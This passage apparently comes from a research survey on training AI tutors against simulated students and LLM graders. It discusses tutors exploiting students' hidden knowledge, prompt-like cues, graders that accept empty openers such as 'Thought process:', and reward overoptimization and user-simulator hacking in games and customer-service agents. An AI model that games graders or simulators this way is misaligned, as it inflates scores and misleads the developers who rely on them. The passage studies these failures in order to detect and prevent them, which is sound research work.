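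The different instructions may explain why the two studies' results on capability differ. Raphael's profile describes the faulty procedure step by step, so a model that is better at following instructions can follow it more closely. An instruction to act like a fifth-grader doesn't specify which questions to miss. Neither study tested both kinds of prompt.

The remedy is to take the text away after the model has read it and written down at most four facts. In a second prompt, the model has to answer from those facts alone. With Llama-3.3-70B, this reduces the gap to the pupils' mean from 27.9 points to 3.7, and the divergence from 0.679 to 0.093. With GPT-5.4, the gap only falls from 28.7 points to 12.9.

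The simulated pupils still tend to get different questions wrong than real pupils do. For the same Llama model, the correlation between how difficult the questions are for real and simulated pupils rises only from 0.24 to 0.30. When the real pupils are split into two halves, the same correlation between the halves is 0.90. Random guessing gives 0.41, presumably because questions with more options are harder for everyone. Another version, in which the model sees the question first and picks out two facts, raises the correlation to 0.46 but leaves the mean score 23.8 points too high.

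The remedy would not work for Raphael, because nobody can delete subtraction from a model the way they can delete a text from its context. The work on persona mixture models suggests having a supervisor model estimate how likely such a learner is to know a fact or method, then accept the answer with that probability. This could limit how much the simulated student uses knowledge in its weights, but the idea is still exploratory.

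### What a cue is worth to the tutor

If a simulated student can solve the problem but is holding back, the tutor earns its reward by getting it to stop. Let *q* be the share of test attempts in which the model stays in its role, and *k* its solve rate when it does not. If it always fails in the role, then

P(correct) = (1 − *q*) · *k*

With invented values of *q* = 0.9 and *k* = 0.95, the student scores 9.5% on the pre-test. If the tutor's messages lower *q* to 0.3, the student scores 66.5% on the post-test, a simulated gain of 57 points. The tutor could achieve this by explaining borrowing so well that Raphael would plausibly understand it. It could also earn the same reward with some cue that makes the model stop playing Raphael, such as a story about apples or a particular phrase.

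Testing the student on a new problem doesn't remove this incentive. Hiding the tutor's messages still leaves the student's own correct work in its context, which makes further correct work more likely.

Macina and colleagues point out that their tutor cannot lower the student's baseline, because they measure it before any dialogue. But a persona prompt lowers the baseline before the dialogue starts, and the tutor can then get credit for the difference by undoing the prompt's effect. The researchers warn that students prompted to act confused "exhibit performative errors and learn unnaturally well".

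The replay experiment gives a rough idea of the size of the effect, because a pre-test resembles the remark alone and an ordinary post-test resembles the same remark after a conversation. In subtraction, GPT-5.3-chat breaks the profile 62% of the time with the remark alone and 88% of the time after a conversation. The selection of cases inflates this difference, and breaking the profile does not always mean answering correctly.

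No experiment has shown a trained tutor exploiting hidden knowledge in this way. The leaks occurred with human teachers who were not rewarded for causing them, so the claim that trained tutors would exploit them is inferred from how the reward works. Yuan and colleagues have a similar worry that trainee teachers will learn to rely on simple hints if the simulated pupils they practise on seem to master a difficult concept right after one.

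### A weaker model's real mistakes

The Llama-3.1-8B student used by Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues and by Macina and colleagues has no assigned ignorance to abandon. But a wrong answer from it doesn't show that it lacks the method. Suppose it attempts one problem 16 times and succeeds in 4 of them. If the answer is hard to guess, the model must be able to use a working method, at least sometimes. Let *m* be how often it chooses that method and *e* how often it then carries the method out correctly. Ignoring lucky answers,

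P(correct) = *m* · *e*

For example, *m* = 0.3 and *e* = 0.85 give a success rate of about 0.26, or 4 successes in 16. If a dialogue raises *m* to 0.8 and leaves *e* unchanged, the student succeeds about 11 times in 16. The gain is large and the earlier errors were real, but the student already knew the method and now only uses it more often.

TutorRL trained only on problems that the student had solved at least once in 64 attempts, which makes this kind of gain likely. It excluded the problems the student never solved, where a gain would be the best evidence that the tutor had supplied something new.

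A researcher could check whether a tutor is teaching new material or improving retrieval by splitting the simulated gain by pre-test score. If nearly all of the gain comes from problems the student sometimes solved before tutoring, the tutor is mostly improving retrieval. Gains on problems the student never solved would suggest instruction, or copying if the tutor's words are still in view. The pre-test needs many attempts per problem, because a student with a true solve rate of 2% fails all 16 attempts 72% of the time and all 64 attempts 27% of the time.

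### Tutors and students from the same family

Models in the same series, such as Qwen or Llama, usually share much of their training data. If the tutor and the simulated student come from the same series, the tutor might learn to give hints that a pupil would find obscure but that work on the student model because both models have learned the same associations. For instance, "this is the handshake problem" could prompt the student model to use the formula *n*(*n* − 1)/2, but it would not help a pupil who has never seen that problem.

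TutorRL trained a Qwen tutor with a Llama student. *Sherpa* used Qwen for both. Macina and colleagues trained four Qwen tutors with the same Llama student, and what they call "model families" are two architectures within the Qwen series. Yang and colleagues trained a Qwen chess tutor with two different students. None of these projects changed only the model family, so they don't test whether shared associations matter in tutoring.

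The chess experiment comes closest because people judged the resulting tutors. Yang and colleagues trained one tutor with GPT-5.4 as the student and another with a Qwen-based student that they had trained on real players' games. Eight competitive players rated the tutors' advice, giving 74 sets of ratings. They found no misleading factual error in 76% of responses from the tutor before reinforcement learning, 72% after training with GPT-5.4, and 91% after training with the Qwen student. The tutor did better with a student from its own family, contrary to the worry about families. But the Qwen student had learned from human data, and the reward used with it also penalized false descriptions of the board, which the GPT-5.4 reward did not. Either difference could explain the result.

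Macina and colleagues also tested their 27B tutor with a student model it had not trained with, Google's Gemini-3.7-Flash. A judge model scored the tutor 0.96 out of 1 for scaffolding (support that leaves the work to the student), compared with 0.60 for the same model before training. The tutor's style evidently does not depend on having a Llama student. However, these scores rate the tutor's moves and do not measure what the Gemini student learned.

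Choosing a simulated student from a different model family than the tutor's might not remove much hidden knowledge. In the survey experiment, all five models from OpenAI and Google rated well-regarded real items above their twins. In the reading study, models from four developers all scored above 95%. On this evidence, models from different families resemble each other more than they resemble people. To test the effect of family, researchers could train tutors from two families with students from both, match the students' pre-test scores, and see whether each tutor produces larger gains with students from its own family. They would then need to test the tutors on real pupils to find out whether any extra gain was real.

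### Drawing out what pupils half know

Much good human teaching also draws out what someone half knows. Macina and colleagues build on education research in which withholding information leads students to use what they already know and work out their own solutions. A pupil who borrows correctly three times in ten is much like the Llama student with *m* = 0.3. If a few questions make the pupil use the right method more reliably, the human gain rises too, and the tutor is not exploiting a flaw.

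*BEAGLE* (2026) shows how hard it is to tell whether a simulated student learned from a tutor or already knew the material. Its simulated programming students all started with the same assigned knowledge. They solved 30% of the tasks without a tutor, 50% with a simple language-model tutor, and 40% with a tutor that named their errors. *BEAGLE* suggests that prompting such students to reflect may work better than pointing out errors, and notes that this agrees with research on human tutoring. But students that already knew how to fix their programs would produce the same pattern. The rates are all multiples of 10%, so the groups may have been small.

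Even when the defence applies, a simulated student's partial knowledge is unlikely to match a pupil's. Llama-3.1-8B may have seen thousands of competition solutions and still make errors in long arithmetic. A tutor trained with it could learn to hint at techniques that most pupils have never seen. Macina and colleagues' handover gate blocks the most obvious hints of this kind, but a guiding question can still point to the same technique.

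The defence is weaker for a strong model playing a persona. Encouragement is part of a tutor's job when pupils know more than they show because they are shy or not trying. Raphael's profile instead describes a child who cannot borrow in subtraction, so coaxing the right answer out of the model shows nothing about how to teach that child.

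## Wording that student models and graders over-credit

Everything the tutor writes enters the student model's context and acts as a prompt, and some wording makes the model solve more math problems without telling it anything about them. Wording can also raise the score if a language model grades the student's answers or predicts them.

### Tutor messages as prompts

Prompt optimization is the search for text that makes a fixed language model as accurate as possible. *A Survey of Automatic Prompt Engineering* (2025) writes its objective as

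max over *P* of E[*g*(*f*(*P*(*x*)), *y*)]

where *x* is a question, *P*(*x*) the same question with the prompt added, *f* the model, *y* the correct answer and *g* the score for the model's output. If *P* adds a tutoring dialogue instead of a fixed text, this is the solve rate that TutorRL rewards. A tutor in such a system is partly a prompt writer. It earns the same reward whether its message explains the mathematics or just makes the student model more careful.

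Asawa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) built something close to a tutor in *How to Train Your Advisor*. Their small advisor model reads a task, sometimes along with a frozen model's first attempt at it, and writes advice. The frozen model, which they also call the student, then answers, and GRPO adjusts the advisor based on the answer's quality. On a set of tax calculations, GPT-4.1 mini got 64.8% right alone, 52.0% with an untrained advisor and 76.8% with the trained one.

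In examples from Asawa and colleagues, the advice started out vague and became more specific with training, which suggests that such training doesn't always lead to empty wording. The trained advisor recommended that a programming agent search files for text instead of listing directories. But the researchers chose tasks for which the student lacked knowledge, such as translating from Kalamang, a language with very little written material, so the student had a lot to gain from the content of the advice. If a maths tutor's student model already has the method in its weights, it has less to gain from an explanation, so wording could make up more of the tutor's reward.

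### Phrases and gibberish that worked on older models

The best-known content-free prompt comes from Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*. They started the model's answer with "Let's think step by step" and let it continue. On GSM8K, the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 rose from 10.4% to 40.7%. They also compared 16 phrases on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems that take several steps. Some of the results were:

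| Start of the answer | Correct |
| --- | --- |
| No phrase | 17.7% |
| "Let's think step by step." | 78.7% |
| "First," | 77.3% |
| "Let's think" | 57.5% |
| "Don't think. Just feel." | 18.8% |
| "Abrakadabra!" | 15.5% |

None of these phrases contains arithmetic. The successful ones make the model write out its working before it answers, so each step is in its context when it writes the next. Phrases that don't suggest working didn't help. *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (2022) used an automatic search to find a longer version, about working in steps "to be sure we have the right answer", which raised the MultiArith score to 82.0%.

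Reinforcement learning also found prompts that mean nothing to a person. Deng, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *RLPrompt*, trained a small network to write prompts of two or five tokens for frozen models. With five-token prompts, RoBERTa-large classified an average of 75.8% of texts correctly across seven datasets, compared with 68.6% with human-written prompts. Many of the learned prompts were gibberish, such as "Parameters Comparison )=( Compare either", which was used to rewrite a review with the opposite sentiment.

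Many of these prompts also worked on other models, and prompts from small models often worked as well or better on larger ones. So even if a gain persists with a different student model, it may come from both models responding in a way that people don't.

### Whether newer models still respond

The step-by-step phrase has lost much of its effect. In *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested eight models on 198 graduate-level science questions, asking each question 25 times per prompt. Compared with an instruction to answer without any explanation, "Think step by step" improved the average score of Gemini 2.0 Flash by 13.5% and that of Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 11.7%. That comparison overstates the phrase's benefit, because many models already write out some reasoning unless told not to. For three models with built-in reasoning, the effects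 were 2.9%, 3.1% and −3.3%.

A different instruction may still matter for models that decide how long to reason. *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025) recommends telling such models to "think hard", and reports that this is more consistent than leaving the choice to the model. In its example, ChatGPT-5 miscounted the references in a document after thinking for less than 5 seconds, but counted them correctly in another conversation after about 400 seconds. This is an anecdote, but a tutor that got its student to reason for longer could raise the student's score without teaching it anything.

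Learned prompts still work very well on recent models. *RLPE* (Singhal, Maamari and Tambwekar, 2026) used GRPO to train a 9-billion-parameter model to write prompts for a frozen gpt-oss-20b. The prompt writer is given ten of the frozen model's attempts, marked right or wrong, and writes one prompt for the whole benchmark. Its prompts raised accuracy by 16.8 percentage points on a set of puzzles, 12.2 on hard reasoning problems and 41.4 on planning problems, compared with 5.5, 4.4 and 17.1 for prompts the same model wrote before training. The trained model's prompts also helped models six times larger and models from other families.

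A text that is the same for every question, and therefore can't address an error in any particular answer, can raise a current model's score by 12 points or more. Some of this text may be sound advice that would also help people, because the prompt writer can see which mistakes the model tends to make. Singhal and colleagues believe most of a prompt's effect comes from guiding the model's reasoning. They chose benchmarks where more reasoning helps and ran gpt-oss-20b at its lowest reasoning setting, so the gains are probably larger than they would be elsewhere.

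Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025), in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, report that machine-optimized prompts that look like gibberish, made mainly of punctuation and rare nouns, can still steer modern models. According to *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs* (2025), models can partly restore the order of scrambled keywords, and such text often works on several models. A tutor is less likely to discover gibberish than Deng and colleagues' network was, because it starts as a fluent chat model and learns only from messages it happens to produce, which are very often polite general instructions and hardly ever strings like these.

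### A tutor that opens with an instruction

Suppose a tutor begins some of its dialogues with "Work through the problem in steps, and check your answer before you give it." The following numbers are invented. Without this opening, the student model works in steps in half of its test attempts and gets 40% of those right. In the other half it answers straight away and gets 20% right. Its pre-test score is therefore 30%. With the opening in its context, it works in steps 90% of the time, and its score is

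0.9 × 0.40 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.38

After the tutor tells the student to work in steps, the student's post-test score is 8 points higher, even though the tutor has not said anything about mathematics. The instruction applies to any problem, so the gain is the same when the student is tested on a new one. Even if the tutor's messages are hidden during the test, a student that has already written its replies in steps will probably keep doing so.

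This opening doesn't help a pupil who doesn't know the method. For a pupil who knows the method but rushes, it is like the reminder to check one's work. In that case, the tutor is exploiting the student model only if real pupils follow such advice less than the model does.

GRPO would quickly reinforce the opening. The average difference in reward between dialogues with and without it would reach twice its standard error after about nine problems, if four of the eight dialogues on each problem began with it, the dialogues were otherwise alike, and each had eight test solutions. Once every dialogue has the opening, it no longer gives an advantage, but it stays because the reward doesn't penalize it, as with telling in Macina and colleagues' experiments.

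A fluency penalty, which lowers the reward for text that a language model rates as improbable, is an obvious defence against strange prompts. Deng and colleagues tested a similar restriction on prompts for rewriting reviews. With the restriction, the prompts' average perplexity, a measure of how improbable they are, fell from about 254,000 to 82. The prompts also became less effective, and the score for preserving the content of the review fell from 72.1 to 52.4. A fluency penalty would probably keep a tutor from writing nonsense, but it wouldn't stop the opening, which is ordinary English that one would expect from a tutor. A judge that checks for leaked solutions or a bad tone wouldn't stop it either.

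This tutor is hypothetical. The prompt-optimization experiments behind it make it plausible that training could produce such an opening, but this has not been observed. The opening's effect would also depend on the student. TutorRL's student already writes out a full solution on the test, so an instruction to work in steps might add little. The instruction could have more effect on a strong model playing a careless or distracted pupil.

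### Graders that accept empty answers

TutorRL tests its student on problems with numerical answers, so a program can mark them. Explanations and essays need a grader that can interpret text, usually another language model.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered this weakness in LLM graders when one of their training runs collapsed. They were using reinforcement learning to train a model to solve problems, with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct grading each response against the question and the correct answer. The responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and ended up as bare openers such as "Thought process:", which the grader kept accepting as correct. This is direct evidence that training can lead a model to exploit a flaw in its grader, but the model was being trained to solve problems, not to tutor.

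Zhao and colleagues then submitted ten empty responses to questions from five collections. The responses included a blank space, a colon and the word "Solution". The table shows how often some of the graders marked them correct.

| Grader | Average over all responses and collections | Highest for one response on one collection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
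| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Master-RM-7B | 0.1% | 2.9% |

As a grader, GPT-4o accepted "Let's solve this problem step by step", which is almost the same sentence that had once helped models solve GSM8K word problems, as the correct answer to 53.6% of them.

Larger graders can be easier to fool. Among the Qwen2.5 models, the 32B and 72B versions were fooled more often than those with 7 to 14 billion parameters, which combined few false acceptances with good accuracy. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, attributes a weakness of this kind to graders solving the question themselves instead of assessing the response, which larger models do more. One of Zhao and colleagues' tests fits that explanation. When they gave Qwen2.5-72B the response and the correct answer without the question, its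 average rate of false acceptances on GSM8K fell from 87.6% to zero. On more open-ended questions, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, and a grader often needs to see those questions to judge the answer.

Asking the grader to reason first and taking a majority vote of five verdicts raised Qwen2.5-7B's false-positive rate on GSM8K from 12.8% to 87.6%. Retraining worked much better. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 model-written solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, labelled these as wrong and added them to an existing set of 160,000 graded answers. The resulting grader, Master-RM-7B, almost never accepts the empty responses and agrees with human graders as closely as GPT-4o does. Zhao and colleagues did not test it against a model trained to fool it.

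A tutor can exploit a grader's weakness only by influencing what the student writes. It could tell a compliant student model to begin each answer in a particular way, but teaching key terms is a more natural route. Suppose the test asks why leaves look green, and the tutor has taught the student to mention chlorophyll, absorption and wavelength. The student writes "Chlorophyll absorbs green wavelengths, so the leaf looks green." This answer includes all the terms but gets the explanation backwards, because chlorophyll mostly absorbs red and blue light. A grader that gives credit for vocabulary might still accept it. *GradingAttack* (2026) reviews earlier work in which shuffled words, or extra adjectives and adverbs in wrong answers, misled automatic short-answer graders, most of them older and simpler than today's. If the grader judges understanding from the conversation, a tutor might also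 gain by getting the student to say that everything is now clear. Both the key-term case and this one are inferences from how graders behave.

A tutor that teaches students the terms a grader rewards may be gaming the test without exploiting the student, as when it gives away the answer to the tested problem, because human pupils who had memorized the same terms would also fool the grader. The simulated student is also at fault if it is quicker than people to repeat terms or say it understands. That seems likely, given how easily student models accept corrections, but nobody has measured it in this setting.

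The judge of the tutor's conduct is more exposed to such wording, because the tutor writes part of the judge's input. For this judge, TutorRL uses Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a model in the size range that did best in Zhao and colleagues' comparison. But they tested verdicts on correctness, and their results may not carry over to verdicts on leaking answers and tone.

### A predictor in place of a test

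Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*, trained the tutor mentioned earlier that learns from predicted correctness instead of a post-test. They started from Llama-3.1-8B and used conversations from MathDial. For each point in a conversation, they collected four possible next messages, one from the human tutor and three from language models, and scored each message as

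*s* = λ · *y* + (1 − λ) · *r*

Here *y* is the predicted probability that the student's next reply will be correct, and *r* is GPT-4o's overall rating of the message, rescaled from 1–10 to 0–1. GPT-4o bases its rating on six criteria: accuracy, helping the student progress, identifying the error, giving a useful hint, withholding the answer and encouraging the student. The usual setting was λ = 0.5.

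A language model called LLMKT makes the prediction by estimating the student's mastery of each skill the tutor's question requires and combining the estimates. Given one question that a student answered correctly and one that a student got wrong, it gives the first a higher probability of a correct answer 76% of the time. That figure comes from MathDial, where GPT-3.5 plays the students, so it doesn't measure the predictor's accuracy on human replies.

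Scarlatos and colleagues first fine-tuned the tutor on messages from GPT-4o. They then trained it further with preference optimization, using pairs of messages whose scores differed by more than 0.1.

| Tutor | Predicted chance of a correct reply | GPT-4o's rating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human tutors | 0.45 | 6.97 |
| GPT-4o | 0.49 | 9.40 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned on GPT-4o's messages | 0.47 | 8.93 |
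| The same model after preference optimization | 0.65 | 9.37 |

The trained tutor gets a much higher prediction than GPT-4o and almost the same rating. But the tutor also writes the question that the prediction is about, so it can raise its score by asking an easier one. In a post-test, by contrast, every dialogue on a problem leads to the same test question.

Suppose a problem takes two steps and the student gets each step right 60% of the time. If the tutor asks for the whole solution, the predicted chance of a correct reply is 36%. If it asks for one step at a time, the average predicted chance rises to 60%, but the student's chance of getting both steps right is still 36%.

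The trained tutor moved in this direction. In one conversation, a shopkeeper buys strawberries at $50 a dozen and sells them at $30 for half a dozen, and the student has confused revenue with profit. The human tutor points out that the strawberries cost money and tells the student to try again, and the prediction is 0.33. GPT-4o works out the profit on half a dozen and asks the student for the total, and the prediction is 0.59. The trained tutor says it will first find the cost of half a dozen, then asks, "If \$50 is for 12, how much is \$50 divided by 2?" The prediction is 0.84, although the student only has to do a division.

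GPT-4o rated both its own message and the trained tutor's message 10 out of 10. If both had been candidates in training, their scores would have differed by 0.5 × (0.84 − 0.59) = 0.125, which is enough to create a training pair in which the easier question is preferred solely because of the prediction. Scarlatos and colleagues included the rating partly to discourage oversimplified messages, but none of the rating's six criteria covers the question's difficulty.

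They discuss this behaviour openly and see it as a strength. They say the tutor gets higher predictions mainly by asking concrete, more feasible questions. According to them, these questions sometimes require only simple arithmetic but are typically more involved, and they give the example of how long a 200 GB download takes at 2 GB per minute. They don't report how often each kind occurs.

Two university students compared the tutors' messages at 50 points in the conversations. On average, they ranked the trained tutor's messages as more likely to lead to a correct reply than those of GPT-4o or the human tutors, and they also rated its teaching higher. The two students agreed very little, with a rank correlation of 0.06 on which messages were likely to lead to a correct reply. The instructions told them to consider the task in each message, so a good ranker would also have favoured messages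 that asked easier questions.

The shift towards easier questions is the only behaviour here that researchers have seen in a trained tutor. It may not be an exploit of the predictor, because a real pupil is also more likely to get $50 ÷ 2 right than the whole profit calculation, and breaking a problem into parts is often good teaching. But the reward doesn't measure whether the pupil could later choose those parts without help. Scarlatos and colleagues did not test real students, and they list assessing students after the dialogue as a goal for future work.

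## What optimization does with a flawed simulator

A student model that over-credits a certain phrase will still score a tutor fairly if the tutor never uses it. In an evaluation, the flaw affects the score only when the tutor triggers it. Training, however, compares many ways of tutoring and favours those that score highly, which are more likely than average to trigger the flaw.

### Why a simulator overrates the winner

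Suppose *k* tutors would all produce the same human gain, and the simulator's error on each tutor, *b*, is normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation *s*. Each tutor's simulated gain is then right on average. But a developer who keeps the tutor with the highest simulated gain keeps the one with the largest *b*, because the tutors differ only in *b*.

| Tutors compared | Average error on the winner | If *s* is 3 points |
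| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.5*s* | 4.6 points |
| 100 | 2.5*s* | 7.5 points |
| 1,000 | 3.2*s* | 9.7 points |

An error of 3 points either way might be acceptable for judging a single tutor. But if the same simulator is used to pick the best of 100 equally good tutors, the winner's score will be 7.5 points too high. Testing the winner again on new problems removes the error that came from luck with the problems, but not the error that comes from an artifact of the student model, which will respond in the same way again.

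Selection can still be worthwhile when the tutors differ in quality. Suppose human gains vary between tutors with a standard deviation of 4 points, and the simulator's errors are independent of those gains, with a standard deviation of 3. Simulated gains have a standard deviation of √(4² + 3²) = 5. Out of 100 tutors, the one with the highest simulated gain scores about 12.5 points above average, of which 8.0 points are real and 4.5 are error. With a perfect simulator, the developer would have picked a tutor 10 points better than average. The developer overestimates the chosen tutor's gain but still gets a much better tutor, and comparing more tutors would help further.

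Rare, large errors do more damage. In another invented case, one tutor in a hundred has a habit that adds 30 points to its simulated gain and nothing to its human gain. The simulator is otherwise exact, and human gains again vary by 4 points. For a tutor picked at random, the simulator's average error is only 0.3 points. The winners do as follows, measured against the average tutor's human gain:

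| Tutors compared | Winner's simulated gain | Winner's human gain | Human gain with an exact simulator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 8.4 | 5.6 | 6.2 |
| 100 | 23.4 | 4.4 | 10.0 |
| 1,000 | 36.0 | 6.0 | 13.0 |

Among ten tutors, usually none has the habit, so the best teacher scores highest. Among a hundred, there is a 63% chance that at least one has it, and that tutor scores highest however badly it teaches. Searching a hundred tutors instead of ten therefore produces a much higher score and a slightly worse teacher. Among a thousand, about ten tutors have the habit, and the best teacher of those ten scores highest. A developer who checked the simulator on a few ordinary tutors would probably have missed the problem.

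### How gradient training differs from picking the best

Reinforcement learning changes the tutor a little after each batch of dialogues, then uses the changed tutor to generate the next batch. Over many batches, the tutor can come to exploit a combination of small simulator errors that no single tutor on a fixed list would exploit.

Suppose the error's standard deviation of 3 points in the first table comes from 100 small habits, each worth 0.6 points of false gain and each present in half of the tutors. The best of 1,000 tutors has somewhat more of these habits than average, which raises its error by about 9.7 points. Training can reinforce each habit separately, so it can produce a tutor with all 100, whose error is 30 points above average, or ten times the standard deviation. Developers could not have estimated the simulator's error on such a tutor from the tutors they started with, because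 none of those had close to all 100 habits.

A false gain also doesn't need to be large for training to reinforce it. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in a group, so if two of eight otherwise equal dialogues contain a rewarded habit, those two get the same advantage whether the habit adds 5 points or 50. In practice, chance differences between the dialogues hide small effects in any one group. But over thousands of groups those differences cancel, while the habit's effect is always in the same direction. If each update multiplies the odds of the habit by 1.02, a habit that starts in 1% of dialogues appears in half of them after about 232 updates.

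Gradient training can reinforce only what the tutor actually does, a limitation that a search over very different tutors would not have. A TutorRL run has roughly 16,000 sessions, so a habit that occurs once in 10,000 dialogues would appear once or twice, which is rarely enough for training to reinforce it. The untrained TutorRL model already leaked the solution in 29% of dialogues, so training had plenty of examples of this behavior to reinforce.

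### Earlier cases in games and chatbots

Researchers saw this problem in learned simulators before anyone used them to train language-model tutors. In *World Models* (2018), David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained a neural network to predict what happens next in a version of the video game Doom where the player must dodge fireballs. They then trained an agent entirely inside the network's predictions and tested it in the real game. The score is the number of time steps the agent survives, up to 2,100. A setting called temperature controls how random the predictions are.

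| Temperature of the learned game | Score in the learned game | Score in the real game |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At low temperature, when the learned game had little randomness, the agent found a way of moving that stopped the monsters from shooting. It scored almost perfectly there, but in the real game it did slightly worse than an agent that moved at random, which scored 210. More randomness made the trick unreliable, so the agent had to learn to dodge. Ha and Schmidhuber used an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly scores a population of agents and creates new ones similar to the best, so this kind of failure does not require gradients.

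Chatbot developers met a related problem with reward models, which predict how much people will like a reply. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton let a large reward model stand in for people and trained smaller proxies on its verdicts. As they optimized a chatbot for a proxy, the proxy's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose at first and then fell. They measured optimization by *d*, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized chatbot and the original, and fitted these curves to the large model's score:

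picking the best of *n* replies: *R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β*d*)

reinforcement learning: *R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β log *d*)

In both formulas, α describes the early improvement and β how quickly the proxy's errors outweigh it. The first curve peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and the second at *d* = e^(α/β − 1). Larger proxies had later and higher peaks. For a comparable improvement, reinforcement learning moved the chatbot much further from the original than picking the best reply did, so distance alone doesn't indicate how much exploitation has occurred.

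The large model in that experiment stood in for people, but it was fallible. Enough optimization can hack a large reward model too, as Laidlaw and colleagues found with theirs. For tutors, the corresponding curve would show human students' learning gains over the course of the tutor's training.

### Simulated customers

The nearest direct evidence about simulated people comes from customer service, where an agent talks to a customer and changes a company's records. Zhou, Sun and colleagues measured the simulators' error before any training in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026). They had 451 people play customers in 165 airline and retail tasks, then had 31 language models play the same customers with the same agent. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% of the time with the models. Most of the general-purpose models made the agent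 look more successful than it was with people.

The simulated customers were easier to serve than people. They volunteered details that people left out and seldom pushed back when the agent made a mistake. GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its turns, compared with 15.3% for people, and only 1.0% of its turns were short, compared with 29.0% for people. With four other models, built to imitate users or human behaviour, the agent succeeded less often than it did with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' trouble following the role-play instructions rather than to greater realism.

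A gap of 14 points for one agent means the simulation misjudged that agent's success rate, but it doesn't show that the simulated customers would prefer the wrong agent. The results do show how a simulator can look accurate in evaluation and still be risky to train on. When Zhou and colleagues grouped the tasks by difficulty, success rates with GPT-4o as the customer differed from those with people by an average of 9.6 points, compared with 8.1 points between separate groups of people. But GPT-4o's communication style scored only 31.5 out of 100 for similarity to people's, while people scored 87.4 for similarity to each other. An agent trained with such customers could learn not to ask for missing details, because the customers usually supply them anyway, and the existing agent's score gives no sign of this risk.

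*LOGIGEN* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) trains agents to handle requests governed by company rules. A program rewards the agents for bringing a database closer to the correct final state, so they can't gain reward by fooling a judge, but they still depend on what the simulated customer tells them. The study trained two agents from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, both with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the customer. One agent's customer ran at temperature 0.1, where its replies are very predictable, and the other's ran at 1.0. Both agents were then tested on τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark, with either DeepSeek-V3.2 or GPT-4.1 as the customer.

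| Measure | Trained at temperature 0.1 | Trained at temperature 1.0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reward during training | Higher, and rose faster | Lower |
| Retail tasks with GPT-4.1 as the customer | Peaked at steps 600–700, then fell sharply | Steady or improving, and eventually higher |
| Tasks with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the customer | High throughout, with no decline | Not singled out in the discussion |

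The agent trained with the predictable customer received more reward but performed worse with a different customer. Tests with the training customer did not reveal this problem. Zeng and colleagues call this user-simulator hacking and suggest that the agent learned phrasings that draw extra hints or favourable replies from DeepSeek. The pattern resembles the one in the learned Doom game, where a higher temperature also helped.

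The curves don't prove that explanation. A predictable customer also makes a task easier to learn, so the higher reward alone isn't suspicious. After hundreds of updates with a familiar customer, the agent may have lost the ability to deal with unfamiliar ones, and this overfitting would produce the same decline without any trick that works on DeepSeek. Reading the agent's messages from before and after the peak, and testing them on both customers, could separate the two explanations. GPT-4.1 is also a simulated customer, and agents that do worse with it don't necessarily do worse with people.

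The finding matters for the paper's main results because DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer in both the reinforcement learning and the final tests. The finished 32-billion-parameter agent scores 79.5% on the benchmark, compared with 77.5% for a version trained only by imitation. A two-point advantage measured on the training simulator is weak evidence that reinforcement learning helped. The agent's score may well be sound, though, because it trained at temperature 1.0, a setting that held up with GPT-4.1 in the smaller experiment.

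### A simulator trained to resemble another

Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, changed the simulated user and kept the rest of the training method the same. They begin with a bound on how wrong a simulator can be about a given agent. If a conversation has *T* turns, no single turn earns more than *R*_max, and δᵢ measures how much the simulated user's reply at turn *i* differs from a real user's, then

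|real reward − simulated reward| ≤ *R*_max · Σ (*T* − *i*) · δᵢ, summed from *i* = 0 to *T* − 1

An early wrong reply counts more because it changes everything after it. If δ is the same at every turn, the sum is 28δ for 7 turns and 105δ for 14, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the bound. This quadratic growth assumes every turn can earn a reward. In the experiments, the reward comes only at the end, as with a post-test. The same proof then gives a sum of 7δ for 7 turns and 14δ for 14, which grows only in proportion to the length.

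The bound applies more to evaluation than to training because it holds for one fixed agent. δᵢ is an average over the conversations that agent would have with real users. Training changes the agent's conversations, and δᵢ may be much larger in the new ones. A developer who measured the simulator's accuracy on the untrained agent's conversations would therefore have no guarantee for the trained agent.

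Wang and colleagues trained Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small Google model, on document editing and mathematics. The two simulated users were Qwen2.5-7B with a prompt and the same model after fine-tuning on conversations, a step they call aligning the simulator with human behaviour. They scored editing with BLEU, which measures how closely the wording of the final document matches a reference version.

| Training of the agent | Editing (BLEU) | Maths answers correct |
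| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 32.2 ± 1.5 | 82.3% ± 0.6 |
| Fixed conversation records, no simulator | 33.8 ± 1.8 | 85.0% ± 0.0 |
| Prompted simulator | 26.1 ± 1.2 | 89.3% ± 3.4 |
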